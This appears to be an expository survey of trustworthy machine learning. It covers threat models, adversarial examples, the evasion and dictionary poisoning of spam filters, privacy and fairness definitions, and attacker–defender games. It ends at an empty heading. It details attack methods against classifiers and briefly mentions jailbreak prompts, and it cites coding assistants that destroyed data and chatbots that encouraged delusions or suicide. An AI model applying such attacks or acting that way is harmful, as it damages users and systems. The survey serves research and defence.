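# Trustworthy machine learning: robustness, privacy, fairness and the games between attackers and defenders

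## Classifiers, attackers and threat models

Trustworthy machine learning draws on machine learning, computer security, privacy research and game theory. Researchers ask whether a learned model keeps working when someone is trying to make it fail, whether it reveals the data it was trained on, and whether it treats people fairly, including people who change their behaviour because of it. Much of the work concerns classifiers, such as spam filters, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

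Spam filters are also where much of the field began. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), they were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security, and therefore the first to be attacked.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a label. The classic spam filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score, and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), built two filters of this type from 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, with just under 290,000 weighted features each.

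An image classifier takes a long list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. Like the spam filter, it has a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label flips. The spam filter's boundary consists of the messages that score exactly at the threshold, and the image classifier's consists of the images on which the top two classes tie.

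Training adjusts the weights to make the average of a loss function $L$ over the training data small. The loss is small when the correct label has a high score and large when the classifier is confidently wrong. Neural networks are trained by following the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight affects the loss. The same calculation can show how a small change in each input pixel affects the loss, and many attacks on images start from this input gradient.

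A low loss on old data is useful only if new data resemble the old. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, use the term "stationarity assumption" for the assumption that the training data and the data on which the classifier later works come from the same distribution. This assumption is common and often roughly correct, but a spammer has good reason to break it and can do so by writing different messages.

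Lowd and Meek measured how many extra words it takes to get spam past a filter. A spammer with no access to the filter, guessing from public text which words are typical of legitimate mail, could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed 30. Random dictionary words backfired because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Of the two filters tested, the more accurate one let through 31% less spam under normal conditions. Its ordinary error rate did not reveal that a single added word could supply 63% of the weight needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13% for the other filter's best word.

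Newer filters have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes how DeepWordBug, an algorithm that alters a few characters in well-chosen words, cut a deep-learning classifier's accuracy on a standard set of Enron emails from 99% to 40%.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

How bad such a result is depends on what the attacker could do. A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence itself, because a claim of robustness without one is not scientifically useful. Such a claim is either impossible to refute by experiment or immediately false, because an attacker with no limits can overwrite the filter's weights.

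**Goal.** A spammer wants spam to reach the inbox, which security researchers call a violation of integrity. A company bidding for a contract might want the customer's filter to block a rival's bid, which is a violation of availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds privacy, for attackers who want the training data or the model. In work on images, an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. Barreno and colleagues use "targeted" to mean an attack on one chosen message, so the term may have a different meaning in older papers.

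**Knowledge.** In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and its defence. A white-box spammer would read the most negative weights directly instead of guessing which words have them. A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters or the defence but can often submit inputs and see the resulting labels or scores. Researchers call the cases in between grey-box. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes a further category, no-box, in which the attacker has no direct access.

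An attacker without white-box access to a model can use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, building an attack with full knowledge of the substitute, and using the result on the real model. This works because different models often fail on the same inputs, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered with classifiers for handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Images they altered to fool one small neural network made a smaller network of the same type err 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise caused no errors on that network. Between other pairs of models, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%. Vassilev and colleagues mention a case similar to the spam filter, in which researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a shadow model and applying what they learned from it.

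White-box access is nevertheless the usual assumption in tests because of Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to classifiers. They let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the model, which permits fresh random numbers for each input but rules out a hidden algorithm. A defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but not the reverse. The most demanding white-box test is the adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of how it works.

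A white-box test is better read as a measure of the worst case than as a forecast of real attacks. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that research often treats each item of an attacker's knowledge or capability as either present or absent. Real attackers can also use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

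**Capability** is the part of the threat model that specifies what the attacker can alter, how much, and at what stage. Most attacks on the spam filter so far happen at test time, when the filter is already trained and the attacker changes only the message. Researchers call this evasion, and they call the edited input an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong.

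Poisoning happens earlier. The attacker alters the data from which the model learns. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), did this to SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. They assumed an attacker who could write the body of an email but not its headers, and whose messages would always enter the training set with the label "spam". That sounds harmless, since the messages are spam. But SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score

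$$P_S(w) = \frac{s}{s+h},$$

where $s$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h$ the share of legitimate messages that do. Take a word that occurs in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0. Now the attacker sends 101 emails, each containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The share $s$ rises to about 2%, $h$ stays at 0.2%, and the score jumps to 0.91. The same happens to a great many other innocent words at once. With those 101 emails, 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The 1% flatters the attack somewhat, as Nelson and colleagues concede: by word count, dictionary emails making up 2% of the messages outweighed all the original mail seven to one.

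In a privacy attack, the attacker usually queries the finished model and draws conclusions from its answers, without altering the messages or the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. If a filter was trained on a company's mail, this could reveal whether a certain email ever existed. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, points out that a failed attack does not show that a model is safe, since a stronger one may succeed. Privacy researchers therefore use differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the outcome of training.

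With so many combinations, a success rate means little on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or goals.

### Distances, budgets and robustness at a point

For images, the threat model usually limits the size of the change. The attacker takes a real image $x$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of changes with one entry for each pixel value, subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. (Differential privacy uses the same letter for an unrelated quantity, the privacy parameter.) The subscript $p$ says how to measure the change, and two choices dominate:

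- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value up or down by at most 8 steps, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses 8/255 as the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs with 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, each.

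An $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little. With a budget of 1.5, the attacker could push two of the 3,072 values all the way from 0 to 1, or shift every value by just under 7 steps.

Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", looked for the smallest $\ell_2$ change to an image that would produce a label of their choosing. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They could also make a well-known network label various pictures as ostriches. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for why such small changes matter, which uses the same arithmetic as the spam filter. If the score is a weighted sum, $w \cdot x$, adding $\delta$ changes it by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker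 does best by moving every value by the full $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ values and weights of average absolute size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that is about $96m$, though no value has moved by more than 8 steps. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel.

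Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25, which is large but left the digits legible. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) supports this with theory for convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

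The property that a defender wants can now be stated exactly. A classifier $f$ is robust at a point $x$ with correct label $y$, for a given norm and budget, if

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

Robustness at $x$ requires the classifier to be correct on every allowed perturbation, so a single successful attack disproves it. Failed attacks don't prove it, however many there are, because an untried perturbation might still succeed. For the linear classifier, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation moves the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so the classifier is robust at any correctly classified input whose score is further than that from the threshold. Deep networks have no such formula, and Carlini and colleagues note that computing their worst case exactly is usually intractable.

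The definition also leaves out many attacks, such as rotating the picture. It fits the spam filter badly because counting changed words doesn't measure whether the message still sells something, which is what the spammer needs. Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on $\ell_p$ distance match real threats poorly, but defend using them because a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Their argument is a good reason to take failures seriously, but it gives much less reason to trust a model that succeeds under these limits.

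### The contest as a game

Barreno and colleagues describe attack and defence as a game with two players. A player's strategy is a full plan of action. The defender's strategy is a procedure for training a classifier, and the spammer's is a procedure for producing messages, given what the spammer knows under the threat model. Once both have chosen, the defender trains the filter, the messages arrive, and each error carries a penalty. A player's payoff is a number that measures how well the game went for that player. In a poisoning attack, the spammer also influences the training data.

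The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss. Barreno and colleagues assume something close to this, mainly to keep the exposition simple. Real spam doesn't fit this assumption. A message full of padding and odd spellings may get past the filter but sell less, and a legitimate invoice sent to the spam folder hurts its recipient without earning the spammer anything.

A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a fixed choice by the other player. If the classifier is already fixed and the attacker's payoff is the defender's loss, the best response for a single image is the perturbation

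$$\delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

Most white-box attacks on images search for $\delta^*$ and usually find an approximation. The defender can respond as well. In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining made the good-word attack less effective, after which a spammer would presumably look for new words. If the spammer and defender reached a pair of strategies where neither could gain by changing strategy alone, they would be at a Nash equilibrium.

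## How researchers define trustworthiness

Researchers now use "trustworthy" to cover security, privacy and fairness, though at first the word covered little more than security. A spam filter can fail in all three ways, and different specialists study each. Spam that gets past the filter is a security problem, and a leaked training email is a privacy problem. If the filter blocks more legitimate mail from one group of senders than from another, it is unfair.

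### From security to a shared field

In 2018 the US National Science Foundation funded a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Penn State, with a five-year grant of $9.98 million from its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme. The members came from six universities and worked in security, machine learning and statistics. The project's abstract, CPS-VO's *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, divides the research by type of attack: altered inputs to a finished model, corrupted training data, and abuses such as generating fake content or stealing a model by querying it. It doesn't mention privacy or fairness. A later poster from the centre mentions both, but only among the effects of machine learning that the centre wanted to publicise, and the centre's three lines of research were still about attacks and misuse.

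Other researchers were defining trustworthiness more broadly. In 2020 a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, invited people from machine learning, computer security, data privacy, and fairness and ethics. The organisers' call, *Towards Trustworthy ML*, criticised much existing work for keeping to problems that were mathematically convenient but "hard to translate to the threats that target real-world systems".

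The area now has its own conference, Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), run by the engineering society IEEE. For its fourth meeting, in Munich in March 2026, the organisers called for papers on the "security, privacy, and fairness" of learning algorithms and systems. New attacks and new defences come first among the eight topics in the call. Privacy is a separate topic, and fairness is grouped with interpretability. For the 2025 meeting, IEEE said one aim of the conference was to develop "a unified, coherent scientific community", which suggests that the organisers thought the community was not yet unified.

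Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has followed the same path. She was a postdoctoral researcher with Dawn Song, one of the centre's founding members. *Bo Li*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences, places trustworthy machine learning "at the intersection of machine learning, security, privacy, and game theory". Game theory is included as a method that helps researchers work out what an attacker will do once a defence is in place.

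### The competing lists

Accuracy alone often cannot settle which model to use. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: many models reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features. Someone has to choose among them on other grounds. Vidal and Ferry define trustworthy machine learning as a collection of such further requirements, and note that the definitions vary between communities. Five of the lists in circulation are:

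- SaTML's call for papers: security, privacy and fairness.
- Li's research, according to UChicago: robustness, privacy and generalisation, which is performance on data that the model has not seen.
- Cresswell: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification.
- NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check.
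- The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by an expert group: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Cresswell explains robustness mainly through adversarial examples. NIST puts adversarial examples and poisoning under "secure and resilient", and uses "robustness" to mean maintaining performance in a wide range of circumstances, including unplanned uses. The European group wants AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and applies "robust" to the social environment as well as the technology. SaTML doesn't list robustness, but would count much of what Li calls robustness as security.

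The lists also differ because they serve different purposes. Researchers need properties that an experiment or a proof can establish, so the academic lists describe a model or the procedure that trained it. NIST and the European group wrote for organisations that build, buy and run AI systems, so they also cover accountability, which concerns who answers for a mistake and how the injured person gets redress. No calculation on the classifier $f$ can establish accountability, so the official lists are vague about measurement. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, and the European group turned its requirements into a checklist that developers use to assess themselves.

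Each list has gaps. Li's three properties don't include fairness, and SaTML's three don't include ordinary accuracy. Cresswell calls his selection incomplete and says he left out safety, alignment with human values, diversity, reproducibility, accountability and human agency, among other things. NIST's list has no separate heading for human oversight or the environment.

Only Cresswell gives uncertainty a heading of its own, and it is a useful property for a classifier to have. His example is conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of labels instead of a single one. The developer picks an error rate $\alpha$ and takes some labelled examples that were not in the training data. For each, the developer computes a score that is high when the model's output fits the correct label badly, and then sets a threshold that roughly a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores fall below. For a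 new input $x$, the set $C(x)$ contains every label whose score is under the threshold, and the correct label $y$ satisfies

$$\Pr[y \in C(x)] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a spam filter's set of labels would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, and for a doubtful message the set could include both "spam" and "legitimate". The guarantee depends on a form of the stationarity assumption, so it can hold on ordinary mail but fail under attack.

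Politics also affects the official lists. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a White House plan of July 2025 called for the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A revision is under way. It may change the list of properties, since NIST's current account of fairness begins with "concerns for equality and equity".

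### What language models added

The academic properties all make sense for a classifier that returns a label, but a language model returns text, which can be false, abusive or dangerous even when nothing has been misclassified. DecodingTrust, an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Boxin Wang, Bo Li and colleagues published in 2023, therefore covered much more than the older lists. It tested for toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and machine ethics, along with robustness to adversarial inputs, to unfamiliar inputs and to misleading examples in the prompt. GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but worse when the prompt was designed to mislead, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely.

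Those models are now several generations old, but the list has kept growing in the same direction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Li co-wrote, begins with robustness, privacy and security, then adds a chapter on large general-purpose models. The chapter's topics include jailbreak prompts, which get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse; watermarking, which marks a model's output so others can recognise it; and hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Cresswell also wants a language model to decline to answer when it is uncertain.

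Models that take actions have also changed how researchers define trustworthiness. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agentic systems and gives them a separate index. General lists of trustworthy properties have changed more slowly. Vidal and Ferry open with coding assistants that destroyed data and chatbots that encouraged delusions or helped with suicide. They then discuss transparency, explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy, none of which naturally describes harm to the person using the model.

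### Trustworthiness as stability

The organisers of the ICLR workshop thought that the communities they invited were all studying the instability of learned models. For example, a model may change its label when an attacker barely changes the input, and a model that has memorised a training record behaves differently from one that never saw it. In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) use this idea to define properties such as robustness and privacy. They define each property by a set of allowed changes, and a model has the property if its behaviour stays the same under all of them. They use these definitions to explain why the properties conflict.

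One way to write this down is to let $z$ stand for the thing that may change, $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of allowed changes, and $B$ for the behaviour of interest. Stability then means that

$$d\big(B(c(z)),\, B(z)\big) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C},$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two behaviours are and $\tau$ is the difference that one is willing to accept. For robustness at a point, $z$ is an image, $c$ adds a perturbation within the budget, $B$ is the predicted label, and $\tau$ is zero. The table fills in the same form for privacy and for fairness between groups.

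| Property | What may change | Who changes it | What must stay stable | How researchers measure stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The input, within a perturbation budget | An attacker, after training | The correct label | Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under given attacks; or certified accuracy, the share classified correctly and proved stable within the budget |
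| Privacy | One record in the training data | Nobody: the researcher compares two possible training sets | The probabilities of the training procedure's outputs | The success rate of membership inference; or the privacy parameter, a proved limit on how much the probabilities can differ |
| Group fairness | The group whose results one looks at | Nobody: the researcher compares existing groups | Accuracy, or the share of favourable decisions | The largest gap between any two groups |

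A stable model can still be useless. A filter that delivers every message to the inbox blocks no spam, yet no edit changes its decision, no training record affects it, and it treats every group's mail alike. This is why the first row requires the correct label and not merely an unchanged one. It is also a good reason for Li to include generalisation and for NIST to make "valid and reliable" the foundation for everything else.

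Defining trustworthiness by how a model responds to a change suits robustness best, because there the attacker actually makes the change. In membership inference, the attacker only observes the model. The change from one training set to another is hypothetical, and researchers use it to measure how much the attacker could learn.

Group fairness fits less well. NIST points out that bias can arise without any prejudice or intent to discriminate, so there may be no opponent whose best response a researcher could compute, and there is no budget to limit. Group fairness also compares different people. Suppose a bank's classifier never sees which group an applicant belongs to, and approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B because their incomes differ. The classifier is stable in the sense that altering the group on an applicant's file wouldn't change the decision, but the approval rates still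 differ by 20 percentage points. The bank could close the gap by setting a lower threshold for group B, one of the remedies Cresswell describes. But then altering the group on the file would change the decision for some applicants near the threshold, so the classifier would no longer be stable in that sense.

Changing a person's group is a clearer test for language models than for loan decisions. Binkyte and colleagues suggest replacing "he" with "she" in a request for a recommendation letter and checking that the two letters mean the same. With a loan applicant, it is hard to say which other details should stay the same, since income and work history may depend on the group.

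Explainability needs a more complicated version of the form. Binkyte and colleagues want predictions to stay the same when irrelevant features change and to change in an understandable way when relevant ones do, so somebody must first decide which features are relevant. Accountability doesn't fit the form, because it concerns people and institutions.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards something, and trustworthiness is what justifies that attitude. Either can exist without the other. Of Lowd and Meek's two spam filters, the one that was more accurate on ordinary mail would have inspired more confidence, but it was easier to defeat with a single well-chosen word. Cresswell notes that explanations sometimes hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute such as race. A user reassured by such an explanation trusts an unfair model more. NIST hopes that managing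 risks will make systems more trustworthy and so "cultivate public trust", but the public could also trust a system for bad reasons or distrust it for no reason.

Some philosophers think that trustworthiness doesn't belong on a list of technical properties. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance, which can be disappointed but not betrayed. Mark Ryan applied a similar distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), with the European expert group as one of his targets. He argued that people can rely on an AI system but cannot properly trust it, because it has no feelings towards its users and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. If he is right, the people who build and run a spam filter can deserve trust, but the filter itself cannot, even if it has every property on every list.

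A more practical objection is that even if "trust" only means justified reliance, the properties together are not enough to justify relying on a system. NIST makes a similar point in its framework, where it calls trustworthiness "a social concept" and warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not ensure it. For example, a company choosing a spam filter also needs to know whether the vendor tested it against realistic attackers and would admit to a breach.

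The usual reply is that the properties are necessary conditions that people can check. NIST describes "valid and reliable" as such a condition. If 101 emails can ruin a filter, a company with determined enemies shouldn't rely on it, however honest the vendor is. This reply is reasonable, but it supports refusing trust much better than granting it. A property can also be necessary for one use and irrelevant to another. NIST observes that the characteristics rarely all apply in the same setting, and group fairness matters little in a filter for one person's mail.

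Checking is also harder than the reply makes it sound. Failed attacks don't establish that a system is robust, and a proof of robustness covers only the changes allowed by the threat model. An outsider may not be able to run the tests. NIST notes that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure, private or fair, and harder still to keep track as the system changes. How much access an evaluator needs is an open research question. Schmidt Sciences is funding Li to study it by running automated attacks on AI systems and agents in a virtual environment.

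## Games between attacker and defender, and who moves first

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes one of the first detailed games between a classifier's owner and an attacker, using spam filtering as the example. The filter's owner gains 1 for every message sorted correctly, loses 1 for every spam message delivered, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate message blocked, depending on the version of the experiment. The spammer gains 20 for every spam message that reaches an inbox but loses some of that gain with each alteration, since heavily altered spam sells less. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words and loses 1 for each, so adding more than 20 is never worthwhile.

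### How the spammer and the filter respond to each other

The filter in this game is naive Bayes, which also compares a sum of word weights with a threshold. Suppose that a spam message scores $g$ points above the threshold, and that each possible change $i$ costs the spammer $w_i$ and lowers the score by $s_i$. The spammer wants the cheapest set $S$ of changes that gets the message through:

$$\min_{S} \sum_{i \in S} w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} s_i \ge g.$$

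If the cheapest set of changes costs less than 20, the spammer makes them. Otherwise, the spammer sends the message unchanged. When every word costs the same, the spammer can find the cheapest set by adding the most innocent words first until the score has dropped far enough. When costs differ, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, but Dalvi and colleagues give a fast approximation.

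The filter's owner can do the same calculation and prepare for the result. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. When a message $x'$ arrives, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into $x'$:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

It then weighs this total against the probability that a legitimate sender wrote $x'$.

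Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set to 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93. In a harder version, where the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

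In the word-adding game, the new filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary one blocked two. The new filter improved because the formula gives a message zero probability under "spam" if it looks like undisguised spam that a spammer could profitably have disguised. The filter then treats the message as legitimate, which is also a weakness. Taken literally, the formula would let a spammer who stopped adding words deliver the 387 messages that the ordinary filter used to catch.

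When Dalvi and colleagues had a spammer and a spam filter respond to each other over repeated rounds, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. The spammer padded messages with the words most strongly associated with legitimate mail, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, and the spammer switched to others. Because spam no longer contained the old words, the filter went back to associating them with legitimate mail.

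### Choosing without seeing the other player's move

A Nash equilibrium would end this cycle. Write $C_D(d,a)$ and $C_A(d,a)$ for the costs to defender and attacker when the defender chooses $d$ and the attacker chooses $a$. The pair $(d^*, a^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$C_D(d^*,a^*) \le C_D(d,a^*) \ \text{ for every } d, \qquad C_A(d^*,a^*) \le C_A(d^*,a) \ \text{ for every } a.$$

Dalvi and colleagues stated that an equilibrium always exists in the special case where every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. They thought computing one would generally be intractable. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ ways to classify them, so even 10 features allow $2^{1024}$ different filters.

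The problem becomes manageable if the filter has to be a weighted sum. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied a game in which the filter's owner chooses weights $w$ while the senders of email turn the training messages $x_i$ into new messages $\dot{x}_i$. Neither player sees the other's choice. Their costs are

$$\theta_D = \sum_i c_{D,i}\,\ell_D(w \cdot \dot{x}_i, y_i) + \rho_D\,\Omega_D(w), \qquad \theta_A = \sum_i c_{A,i}\,\ell_A(w \cdot \dot{x}_i, y_i) + \rho_A\,\Omega_A(x, \dot{x}).$$

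The losses $\ell_D$ and $\ell_A$ measure how bad the filter's decision on a message is for each player, and the factors $c$ measure how much that message matters to each player. $\Omega_D$ penalizes large weights, and $\Omega_A$ penalizes moving messages far from the originals. $\rho_D$ and $\rho_A$ set the strength of these penalties. Because the factors can differ between the players, the game need not be zero-sum.

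At least one equilibrium exists if both losses are smooth and convex (curving upwards like a bowl), both penalties are smooth and strongly convex, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. For the equilibrium to be unique, Brückner and colleagues also require the two losses to have the same curvature everywhere and the penalties to be strong enough:

$$\rho_D\,\rho_A > \tau^2\, \frac{c_D \cdot c_A}{\lambda_D\,\lambda_A}.$$

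Here $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_A$ are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties, and $\tau$ measures how far the slopes of the two losses are from cancelling out. A more technical condition holds if, for example, the penalty for altering one message doesn't depend on how the spammer alters the others. If spammers can rewrite messages easily, $\rho_A$ is small, so $\rho_D$ has to be large to satisfy the inequality, and a large $\rho_D$ keeps the filter's weights small.

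Uniqueness matters because the players can't coordinate. If there are two equilibria and each player picks a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly, like two drivers who follow different rules about which side of the road to use, though either rule would work if both followed it. Brückner and Scheffer published an earlier version of the theorem in 2009, but Kanzow later found that its proof wrongly assumed that a property of two matrices carries over to their sum. The corrected theorem still doesn't strictly apply to spam, because a word is either in a message or not, and a set of yes-or-no choices isn't convex, as the theorem requires. Brückner and colleagues suggest treating such features as continuous, which makes the filter more defensive than necessary.

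### When the defender commits first

Many spammers can learn about a filter by sending test messages and seeing what gets through. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) warn in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that a filter built for a Nash equilibrium may be a bad choice against such spammers. Its guarantee holds only if the equilibrium is unique, the spammer plays it too, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter before writing the messages.

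They model the situation as a Stackelberg game instead. The filter's owner is the leader and commits to weights $w$. The spammer is the follower, who sees $w$ and then picks a best response. If $R(w)$ is the set of best responses to $w$, the leader solves

$$w^* \in \arg\min_w \max_{\dot{x} \in R(w)} \theta_D(w, \dot{x}), \qquad R(w) = \arg\min_{\dot{x}} \theta_A(w, \dot{x}).$$

Taking the maximum means that if several responses suit the spammer equally well, the leader prepares for the most harmful one. Nested optimisation problems are hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found a tractable case, in which the spammer's objective penalises the squared distance between old and new messages. The best response then moves each message along the filter's weight vector, and the two nested problems reduce to one.

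The experiments used four collections of real email. Each filter was trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail, then tested on later mail in chronological order. Counting only statistically significant differences, the best Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and lost in 5. Against a filter built for the simultaneous game, it won 16 and lost 14, so modelling the spammer mattered far more than deciding who moves first. A Stackelberg filter that assumed the worst about the spammer, treating the game as nearly zero-sum, lost to the simultaneous-game filter 57 times and won twice.

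The advantage of the game-theoretic filters shrank as the training set grew. It was also small on a collection covering only about three months, probably because spam had hardly changed in that time.

### What it is worth to move second

In a zero-sum game, the value of moving second can be stated exactly. Let $u(d,a)$ be the attacker's payoff, which is also the defender's loss. Then

$$\max_a \min_d u(d,a) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a u(d,a).$$

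On the left, the attacker commits and the defender replies, while on the right the order is reversed. The inequality holds because, for any defence $d'$ and any attack $a'$, the best reply to $a'$ leaves the defender with a loss of at most $u(d',a')$, and the best reply to $d'$ gives the attacker at least $u(d',a')$. So $\min_d u(d,a') \le \max_a u(d',a)$ for every such pair. A player in a zero-sum game therefore never does worse by moving second, and the gap between the two sides is the value of seeing the other player's choice.

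Other games can reward the player who moves first. Suppose a phishing campaign is expensive to launch. If a bank can commit in advance to checking enough messages to make the campaign unprofitable, the criminals stay away and the bank benefits from having committed.

A white-box attack is a Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first, because the attacker sees the finished network before choosing a perturbation. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) proved that this game has an equilibrium for neural networks of a fixed size. With a suitable loss function, the equilibrium network is the most accurate network of that size under worst-case perturbations. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, is meant to find this network. They point out that earlier proofs of a Nash equilibrium in the game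 where both sides move simultaneously needed more flexible strategies, such as probability distributions over classifiers, whereas in practice a defender trains one network.

A transfer attack is closer to a simultaneous game. A game counts as simultaneous if the players choose without knowing each other's choices, even if they act at different times. The defender may have trained the model months earlier, but an attacker who works on a substitute can't react to that choice. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker may know the training data or guess which models are popular. An attacker who can query the real model can react to it, so black-box attacks with queries belong with the Stackelberg games.

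Some authors make the attacker the leader. Brückner and Scheffer object that the attacker would then have to reveal how future data will differ before the defender trains anything, which is the opposite of what one expects from an adversary. Having the attacker move first also makes the defender's job much easier, since the defender only has to train on the altered data. By the inequality, a zero-sum model of this type makes the defender look at least as good as one in which the defender moves first. An attacker-led game does make sense for some questions, such as Gao and colleagues' question of whether there is a best attack against a whole class of networks when the defender can choose any network in the class in reply.

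### A transfer attack worked out as a game

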